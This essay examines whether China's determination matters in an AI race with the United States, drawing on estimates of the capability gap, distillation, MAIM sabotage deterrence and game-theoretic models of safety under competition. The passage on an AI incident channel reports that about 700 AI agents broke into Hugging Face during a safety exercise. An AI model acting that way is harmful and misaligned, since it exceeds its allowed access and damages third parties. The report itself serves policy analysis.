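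China can limit American resources too. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted with the new rule, and promised to safeguard China's "sovereignty, security and development interests". Xi still welcomed Trump to Shenzhen the next day with a hug at the airport. This may mean that China had less at stake than its ministries implied, or that it expected to get more from Trump by being friendly.

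Chinese spending will be much better evidence of what China wants if the country learns to make enough good chips for itself. If it then spends as much as American companies do on training the largest models, the chip shortage probably held it back before. If it puts the chips into factories, cars and phones instead, the case that it wanted a different prize all along will be much stronger.

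## What determination can win in an AI race

Whatever China wants from AI, its determination will matter more in some parts of the race than in others. Sullivan's distinction between war aims helps identify which parts. Strong states usually succeeded when they could achieve their aim by force alone, and usually failed when they needed the opponent to change its behaviour.

Being first to build a powerful AI system is more like a brute-force aim. An American company doesn't need China's consent to train a model, and Chinese resolve won't make the model worse. Unless China is prepared to attack the American project, its determination helps only by making it work harder on its own.

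Some uses of a lead need the rival's consent. Amodei's entente strategy would offer authoritarian governments a share of the benefits if they gave up competing with democracies, and they could refuse. But the United States could win China's foreign customers with better products, or block Chinese cyberattacks, whether or not China agreed.

### How far behind China is

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Both figures are from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The index had recently changed its methods, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the new tests, which may explain part of the gap.

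An 18-point gap is hard to interpret, so researchers usually estimate China's lag in months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones on its index by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In December 2026, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put the gap at six to seven months. It estimates that the true American lead is about two months longer, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

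American government tests give similar results. CAISI, the government's centre for evaluating AI models, found that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind. An American expert told the Council on Foreign Relations that a joint American and British assessment had put Kimi K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), by contrast, concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models had almost closed. The figures behind this conclusion, reported in Fortune (2026), come from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. In March 2026 the top American model led the top Chinese one there by 39 points, or 2.7 per cent. The percentage means little, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, a 39-point lead means that people prefer the American model's answer about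 56 per cent of the time. But a model can answer everyday questions almost as well as a better one and still do much worse on long or difficult tasks, which matter more in a race for powerful AI.

Estimates in months are also rough, because companies release models only every few weeks or months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to compare smooth trend lines, because comparing a Chinese model with the American model just above or below it makes the gap look too short or too long. An estimate of six or seven months could easily be wrong by a month or two.

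### Matching the leader's effort

In the lottery contest, a laggard with enough at stake outspends the leader. China would have to do this from far behind. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the top American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones. Based on how models have improved with more computing power, IFP calculates that this advantage alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead.

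Sixteen times is four doublings. If each doubling is worth the same amount of time, China would gain a little over three months by doubling its computing power, assuming American companies add none of their own.

A determined government can pay for more chips, but manufacturers still have to be able to make them. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT does 2 quadrillion simple calculations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin does at least 35 quadrillion.

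China's other strengths do not make up for this. Qian examines several of them in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which makes it cheaper to run inefficient chips but does not replace the missing ones. It also trains many excellent researchers, but 87% of the Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much as American ones, and their researchers have less computing power to test ideas.

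A determined government could keep funding chip factories through years of losses, which private investors would be unlikely to do. Determination might also persuade some researchers working abroad to go home for less money, though neither effect would close the gap with the leader quickly.

### Following cheaply

China has stayed closer to the United States than its computing power would suggest because its companies follow American ones, which ChinaTalk compares to cycling behind another rider to avoid the wind. Chinese companies can use methods that American companies have proved, and buy training data after the price has fallen. They also train their models on the answers of American models, a technique called distillation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that many developers use distillation legitimately, for example to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute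 is about companies that use it to copy a rival's model without permission.

IFP estimates that distillation makes up about six and a half of the 13 months, as much as China would gain by quadrupling its computing power. ChinaTalk estimates that all forms of following together are worth slightly more, and that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without them. The evidence is scarce, and IFP relied partly on DeepSeek's published experiments with distillation.

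Keeping methods secret does not entirely stop others from catching up. Knowing that something can be done is a reason to put more effort into doing it. Epoch AI describes how a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information was public. Several companies also released reasoning models soon after OpenAI released the first one.

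Laggards can also start from open models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The leading open model in November was Chinese, so open models probably help countries behind China more than they help China.

Determination adds little to this strategy, because following is cheap enough that a country with only a modest interest in AI would do it too. But determination may make a government more willing to let its companies provoke the leader. The White House, for example, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken from American labs.

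How closely a rival can follow also depends on what the leader does. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped distillation and closed the loopholes in export controls. Anthropic has an interest in stopping rivals from copying its models, but the lower end of its range is close to ChinaTalk's estimate.

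A cyclist who stays behind the leader saves energy but cannot win. Likewise, if China only follows, it will never be first, and only first place counts if the first country to build AGI wins everything.

### Choosing a different race

China could instead compete where it is stronger or where the United States cares less. In the earlier example, a laggard that can spend only 20 has a 26 per cent chance of winning against a leader with three times its ability and a stake of 100. If it spends the same 20 in a contest where the two are equally able and the leader's stake is only 50, its chance rises to 63 per cent.

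China's emphasis on putting AI into its factories fits this. In testimony to Congress, Chan lists healthcare, drug discovery, education and government services among other targets of its national programmes. Kahl and Mitre think China is also better placed to turn commercial AI into military capability, because the state requires civilian and military organisations to work together, while the Pentagon is slow to buy new technology. They add that American companies concentrate on wealthy countries, so China can offer subsidised, "good enough" systems to much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

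Determination helps a government keep subsidising these projects before they pay off. But even a half-interested government would choose a contest that suits its country.

Specialising also wins a different prize. Success in factories would be valuable, but it would not protect China from an American system that could break into its computer networks. Kahl and Mitre expect that being first to the best model may not prove decisive, because other countries will soon have models almost as good. Specialising could be the laggard's best option if they are right, but if they are wrong, China could lose the most important race even after winning all the others.

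### Refusing to comply

If the United States pulled far ahead and demanded political change in China, China's position would resemble that of the weaker side in a small war. If Fearon is right that AGI would not make it safe to invade a nuclear power, the United States would have to rely on pressure, such as cutting off trade or technology, until the Chinese government gave in.

Determination could matter a great deal because the contest would be a war of attrition. The Communist Party's leaders would lose an enormous amount by giving up one-party rule, so they would probably accept severe economic losses to keep it. They would have much less reason to hold out over a subsidy or a tariff, so an American lead might win many small concessions but no large ones.

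The closest precedent is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which began in 1945. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, points out that many of the bomb's developers expected a lasting advantage, but the monopoly ended after four years. While it lasted, it did not stop the Soviet Union from bringing most of eastern Europe under communist rule and blockading West Berlin. A large lead in AI might be easier to use than the nuclear monopoly was, because the United States had few bombs at first and did not want another world war.

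Refusal protects only what a government already controls. It cannot stop foreign customers from buying better American products, and it works only if the leader can't destroy the laggard's nuclear forces. The leader could also try to weaken the laggard's will directly. In Kreps and colleagues, Fearon worries that AGI would allow small groups to run mass subversion campaigns. A state could presumably do the same, and a population that no longer trusted its government would be less willing to suffer for it.

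### Threatening the leader's projects

A laggard could also try to stop the leader from building the system at all. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that this threat could keep the peace as states pursue superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. They argue that any state's aggressive bid to dominate through AI would lead its rivals to sabotage the project before it could succeed. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

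Sabotage is a brute-force aim because it delays a project whether or not the leader agrees. But the leader can rebuild, so lasting restraint depends on its compliance. The laggard has to convince the leader that it will sabotage the project again and accept the risk of retaliation. This makes MAIM a contest of resolve, much like a nuclear crisis.

The formula for the highest risk worth running suggests when the laggard would have more resolve than the leader. Suppose each side would lose 990 in a nuclear war. If the leader completes its project, it gains 100 and the laggard loses 200. If the project stops, neither gains or loses anything. The laggard should then accept up to a 20 per cent risk of war to stop the project, while the leader should accept only about 9 per cent to continue, so the leader should back down.

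Now suppose that if the leader stops, the laggard will complete its own project and gain 100, while the leader loses 200. Each side then has 300 at stake and will accept a risk of about 28 per cent, so the laggard loses its advantage. The threat therefore works best if it restrains both sides. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes mutual deterrence as something that would slow both countries down but probably not halt AI progress permanently.

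According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a state that threatens sabotage must draw clear red lines around activities it can monitor, and be both able and willing to carry out the threat. A laggard's determination supplies only the willingness, and most of the criticism of MAIM concerns the other requirements.

Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that states will find it harder to observe each other's progress towards superintelligence than the proposal assumes. Recent experience supports this. DeepSeek's January 2025 model surprised most of the world, and most people had never heard of the company, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. American companies also keep their best models unreleased for months, so a government that waited for a dangerous model to be released might act too late. But acting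 on a false alarm might start a war over an ordinary model.

Credibility is another problem. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that wants much stricter limits on AI, questions whether sabotage could stop a rival from making progress. If projects became hard to sabotage, the laggard would have to threaten missile attacks, which *Against racing to AGI* considers dangerously unstable. A threat to risk nuclear war over a data centre is hard to believe unless the laggard's leaders think their country's survival is at stake.

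In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller writes that a leader could respond by hiding and protecting its projects, threatening to retaliate, or reassuring its rival by being more open or sharing technology. He notes that covert attacks may be hard to attribute, which makes threats of retaliation less effective. This helps a laggard that wants to attack without starting a war, but the leader may mistake a secret attack for an accident, which makes it a poor warning.

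The threat also has to come at the right time. If the laggard draws its red line early, at a system only slightly better than existing ones, few people will believe that it would risk a war. If it waits until the danger is obvious, the leader may already be able to protect the project. The leader can also advance in small steps, none of which seems worth fighting over. The laggard's view of its stake may change quickly too. MIRI describes the calculations involved as volatile, because the stakes are immense and so much is uncertain.

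*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that capable states are likely to threaten sabotage anyway if they see a project as an imminent threat to their survival, and that the right measures could make the situation more stable. MIRI agrees that states will not simply accept the consequences of a rival's unrestricted AI development. The two sides mainly disagree about whether a determined laggard could monitor and sabotage a rival's project well enough for its threat to work.

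### Would one breakthrough settle it?

The weaker sides that won small wars usually did so by outlasting their opponents' patience. An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that AGI would leave no time for this, because the first state to build it would hold a monopoly almost indefinitely and the loser would face a fatal defeat. If so, having far more at stake would not help the laggard, because the contest would end before the leader lost patience.

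For this to happen, the leader's advantage would have to become permanent before the laggard caught up. If the laggard is seven months behind and both sides keep improving at the same rate, the leader has about seven months. If the laggard can no longer follow, the leader may have 13 or 14 months. Either is a short time to build the factories, weapons and defences that would make the lead permanent, even with a very capable AI to design them.

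But a breakthrough could also speed up AI research itself. Suppose the leader suddenly starts to improve five times as fast, while the laggard continues at the old rate from seven months behind. Six months later, the laggard's models are as good as the leader's were seven months earlier, so the gap is still seven months by the usual measure. But at its old rate, the laggard would need another 31 months to match what the leader has now. The usual measure could therefore miss the start of a decisive breakthrough, though a gap measured in points would widen immediately.

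Experts disagree about whether this will happen. Drexel wrote in June 2026 that even many optimistic researchers increasingly doubted it, and that Chinese companies follow too closely for either country to gain a lasting lead. Anthropic thinks a "great acceleration" is beginning, partly because companies increasingly use AI to help train new models. Drexel's argument relies on the past few years, when China stayed close partly by learning from released models. The argument is weaker if the leader can cut off distillation and keep its best system private.

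Even a huge lead might not make the laggard comply if the laggard's nuclear weapons still worked. The leader could become much richer and still need the laggard's government to agree to any demand it could not enforce. If AI could reliably find and destroy those weapons, the leader could remove the government by force. It would then have to control a hostile population, which great powers have often failed to do.

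AI might change that too, because a leader whose machines did most of the fighting would lose fewer soldiers and probably face less opposition at home. In the earlier war of attrition example, a large state with a stake of 10 and monthly losses of 0.5 would fight for up to 20 months. If automation cut its monthly losses to 0.05, it would fight for up to 200 months and could outlast the small state with a stake of 300, whose limit was 30 months.

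A laggard that expected such a breakthrough would have to use its resolve earlier and threaten the project while there was still time to stop it. The contest would then look more like the Cuban missile crisis than the Vietnam War, and the laggard could win only if its leaders recognised the danger in time. If Chinese leaders share the doubts about imminent AGI that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found among their advisers in 2025, they have no reason to risk a war to prevent it.

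## The effect on the leader's caution

A laggard can make an AI race more dangerous without ever catching up, because it can make the leader less careful. A developer that is well ahead can stop to test a worrying system, or wait until researchers understand it better, and still come first. If a rival is close behind and will not give up, the leader might lose the race by delaying.

### What a lead buys

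*Against racing to AGI* uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain the value of time. A developer can safely handle AI up to some level of capability, which safety research gradually raises. Ordinary AI research makes the developer's systems more capable. When they are about to exceed that level, the developer has to hold back or take a risk. Racing also does harm before that point, because it gives safety researchers less time to work with each generation of systems.

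A lead can also leave the leader more money for safety by discouraging the laggard. Suppose the leader in the earlier lottery contest has a stake of 100 and a budget of 30, and spends on precaution whatever it doesn't spend on racing. Against a rival with the same stake, it has 5 left for precaution if the two are equally able, 11.25 if it is three times as able, and 21 if it is nine times as able.

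These savings disappear if the laggard has enough at stake. When a laggard with a third of the leader's ability has its stake tripled to 300, the leader has only 5 left, the same as if it had no lead. When the laggard's stake is 600, the leader has 7.8 left, but only because it now expects to lose and so races less. Its precautions won't make the laggard's system any safer.

### A leader that cares about safety

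In these figures, precaution is whatever is left over, but a leader that fears an accident would be willing to give something up for it. The result then depends on when precaution is useful.

Precaution might be valuable whoever wins, for example because it prevents accidents during development. Suppose a unit of money is worth 2 to the leader if spent on precaution and 1 if kept for other purposes. Each unit spent on racing then means giving up 2 instead of 1, so the leader races less.

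Alternatively, precaution might matter only if the leader wins, because everybody will have to live with the winner's system. Suppose the chance that the leader's system is safe equals the share of the 30 units it spends on precaution. Suppose also that winning with an unsafe system is worth nothing and that the leader has no other use for the money.

The table gives the leader's spending on precaution in each case.

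| Laggard's stake | Precaution is what is left over | Precaution is worth 2 per unit | Precaution matters only if the leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.25 | 18 | 20.5 |
| 300 | 5 | 18.9 | 18.1 |
| 600 | 7.8 | 22 | 17.2 |

If precaution is worth 2 per unit, the leader spends more on it as the laggard's stake rises from 100 to 600, because racing becomes less promising. This worsens the leader's odds, and a laggard with a stake of 100 now wins 40 per cent of the time instead of 25. If precaution matters only when the leader wins, a more determined laggard always reduces the leader's spending on it, but only mildly and never below 15. A determined laggard therefore does the most harm when the leader gives safety little priority.

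Slowing down may reduce the risk more than devoting more computing power to safety research. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies racing from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months and ends in catastrophe 75 per cent of the time. If every company raises its safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the risk falls to 54 per cent. If a common rule slows all three so that the race takes 69 months, the risk falls to 4 per cent.

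Gan took the 18-month and 75 per cent figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not evidence of how dangerous AI is. But if time matters this much, even a leader with a generous safety budget would be in danger if a determined laggard kept it from slowing down.

### Leads and enmity in models of AI races

The best-known model of safety in an AI race is Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's 2016 model, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. Each team has a capability and gives up some speed for safety, and the team that is then fastest wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that no disaster follows. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 in a disaster. Here e is enmity, each team's stake in winning if there is no disaster.

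Suppose the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and chooses safety level s. To overtake, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so that is what it can expect to get by winning. Letting the leader win gives it s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as

s ≤ Δ / e

and the leader chooses the highest safety level that satisfies this. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the race ends safely half the time. If enmity is 0.8, it ends safely a quarter of the time. Doubling the enmity does as much harm as halving the lead.

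Every team in the model has the same enmity, but this reasoning depends only on the runner-up's. A runner-up with more at stake would therefore make the leader less careful, even if the leader's own enmity stayed the same.

Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study two states that learn about a risky technology over time and can deploy it now or wait until they understand it better. The laggard waits if it is far behind or if the two states are only moderately hostile, but cuts corners if hostility is high and it has a real chance of winning. In one example, a laggard that deploys its best technology runs an 11 per cent risk of disaster, while a state that had caught up could deploy an equally powerful version at a risk of 1 per cent.

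The leader may then take more risk too, hoping to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. A lead therefore makes the race safer if it is large enough that the laggard gives up, but a smaller lead can make the race more dangerous. The laggard's choice depends on its enmity multiplied by how well its existing technology works, much as effective strength in the lottery contest depends on stake times ability. Enmity and technology must also each be above some minimum, so hostility alone does not make a hopeless laggard dangerous. Here too, both sides have the same enmity.

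Their model also applies to sharing safety research with a rival. Making a technology slightly safer can raise the total risk, because states may then deploy one they would otherwise have left alone. This is less of a problem when enmity is high, since a determined state is more likely to deploy it anyway.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Revealing how capable each side is can reduce or increase the danger, because states compete less when they discover they are far apart in capability but cut safety drastically when they discover they are close.

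*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* has the bleakest result. If coming second looks bad enough, both sides deploy as if there were no risk, however large the catastrophe would be. A side that expects its rival to deploy cannot protect itself by waiting, because the catastrophe would hit both.

### When only the leader pauses

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence. If the winner raced, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C in a catastrophe, where W is the winner's advantage and again the stake. In one possible outcome, which they call subversion, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

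Roussel and colleagues give both states the same W and C, but neither state's decision depends on the other's W, so their formulas also work when the stakes differ. Suppose the leader would win 75 per cent of the time if both did the same thing, uncertainty about the technology is moderate, and W is 1 for both. Then both race if C is below 0.58, both pause if it is above 1.64, and only the leader pauses if it is in between.

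If W is only 0.5 for the laggard, the leader never pauses alone. Both pause if C is above 0.58. If C is between 0.32 and 0.58, they may both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other. In this example, the laggard exploits the leader's caution only if it cares a great deal about winning.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the risk is high enough, there is an equilibrium in which the leader waits for the follower to catch up, after which both go no faster than safety allows. The equilibrium still holds if the follower races to catch up, provided it slows down when it draws level. If the leader expects the follower never to stop racing,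 it will wait only if the risk is higher still.

Fudenberg and Koh mostly give the two firms the same formula for profit, but one of their results allows the formulas to differ. When the firms start level and the threat of a return to racing holds them back, they can keep to a safe pace forever only if each does better that way than if both raced. The firm that is keener to race can therefore prevent a lasting safe pace. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

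People may also take risks simply because they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind chose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead. Players were also more likely to keep choosing it after both players had chosen it. Winners were less safe on average than losers, so cutting corners may have helped them win. The three versions of the game varied how much risk unsafe players could face but not the size of the prize, so the experiment does not show how a higher stake would have changed their behaviour.

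### Anthropic's condition for pausing

Companies face the same choice as the leader in these models. Anthropic's safety policy originally committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026, it replaced that policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

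*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes Anthropic's reasoning that the risk of catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do. If Anthropic stopped to add safeguards and the others did not, the company would fall behind, and less responsible companies might take the lead.

We would expect this of the leader in the lottery contest, which can take more precautions when its rival is further behind. But developers are also most likely to cut corners in a close race, and the condition removes the obligation to pause at that point. It also doesn't make much difference to Anthropic whether the determined competitor is Chinese or American. Its closest rivals are American, so a lead of six or seven months over China would not be enough if OpenAI were only weeks behind.

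### The calls to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei proposed "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon supported him. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect companies that are already ahead.

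On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan writes that the accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. In his model, the accord would not slow the race, because each company would gain as much from speeding up as before. If one company slows down alone, its rivals also slow down, but by less, so most of the benefit of slowing down comes from a rule that binds everyone.

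Opponents of a pause often point out that an American rule would not bind Chinese companies. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which argued that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Its evidence was that the head of Alibaba had announced a plan to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

### Does a determined rival rule out a pause?

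If China will race whatever the United States does, an American pause of a year would probably let China draw level, because the American lead is only about seven months. The result might also be less safe, because the system everyone has to live with could then come from a developer that had cut corners to catch up.

This is a good argument against a long pause by one country, but not against a short one. American companies could stop for three or four months and still be ahead. China would also find it harder to keep up its pace as it approached the frontier, because it would have no new American models to follow. A Chinese company's plan to spend $53 billion shows that the company is determined, but the government may not be.

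Export controls might let the leader pause for longer. If the laggard can spend only 20, the leader in the lottery contest has nearly 11 left for precaution, even when the laggard's stake is 600. That is almost as much as it had against a laggard with an ordinary stake. But the leader might spend the money on something else, and a laggard that resents the limits may work harder to escape them.

The opposite argument is that a determined rival makes an agreement more valuable, because a race against it wastes more money and carries more risk. Suppose both sides in the lottery contest agree to cut their spending by 90%, which leaves the odds unchanged. The agreement saves the laggard 16.9 if its stake is 100 and 67.5 if its stake is 300. The leader's saving rises only from 16.9 to 22.5, but an agreement would also give it time for safety research, which the example leaves out.

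A laggard with more at stake also has more reason to cheat. If it secretly goes back to spending as much as it likes while the leader keeps to the agreement, it gains an extra 35 with a stake of 100 and an extra 70 with a stake of 300. The gain from cheating doubles, but the benefit from the agreement quadruples, so the threat of a return to racing should deter this laggard more than one with less at stake, as long as the leader finds out about the cheating. If the leader never finds out, the laggard with more at stake is more likely to cheat.

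Unreleased models make cheating hard to detect. Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer a firm can hide its progress, the harder it is to keep both firms to a safe pace, since a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy.

The gap between the two countries also affects whether they can reach an agreement and keep to it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) discusses a plan by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 and start again in 2040. It finds that both countries benefit if both hold back, but a country that holds back alone is left exposed. It also finds that agreements become harder to keep as the two countries become more alike. Cheaper monitoring and a faster response to cheating would make agreements last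 longer.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, consider a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When technological supremacy is very valuable, this works only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. Like leaving an enemy a way out, the bargain could suit a laggard that mainly fears what the leader would do with its lead, but not one that wants the lead for itself.

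### The US-China dialogue

American and Chinese officials have begun to talk about AI, but not about slowing it down. They discussed it during trade consultations in September 2026, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. Xi visited Washington a few days later. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's Foreign Ministry said the two countries had agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

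The American side called this the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it would meet by November. China's ministry said it respected the American wording, which doesn't mean it adopted it.

The incident channel could help keep accidents from being mistaken for attacks. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions that nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. If the target had been in China, Beijing might have taken the break-in for an American attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to tell each other about.

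Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most the United States and China could agree on. The United States is ahead, he said, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. Whatever the stakes, a trailing country that believes it can catch up has a reason to refuse any agreement that would keep the gap from closing.

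In November, Bessent said the United States had established the dialogue, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. The Shenzhen agreement on human involvement in military decisions and the American rule restricting Chinese companies' access to rented chips followed later that month. Washington was therefore trying to reduce the risks of the race while making it harder for China to compete in it.

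Exchanging test methods would help each country make its own models safer, but it would not let either check whether the other was keeping to a limit. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that they start by sharing the locations of their major data centres and what their unreleased systems can do. The agenda Bessent described includes neither.
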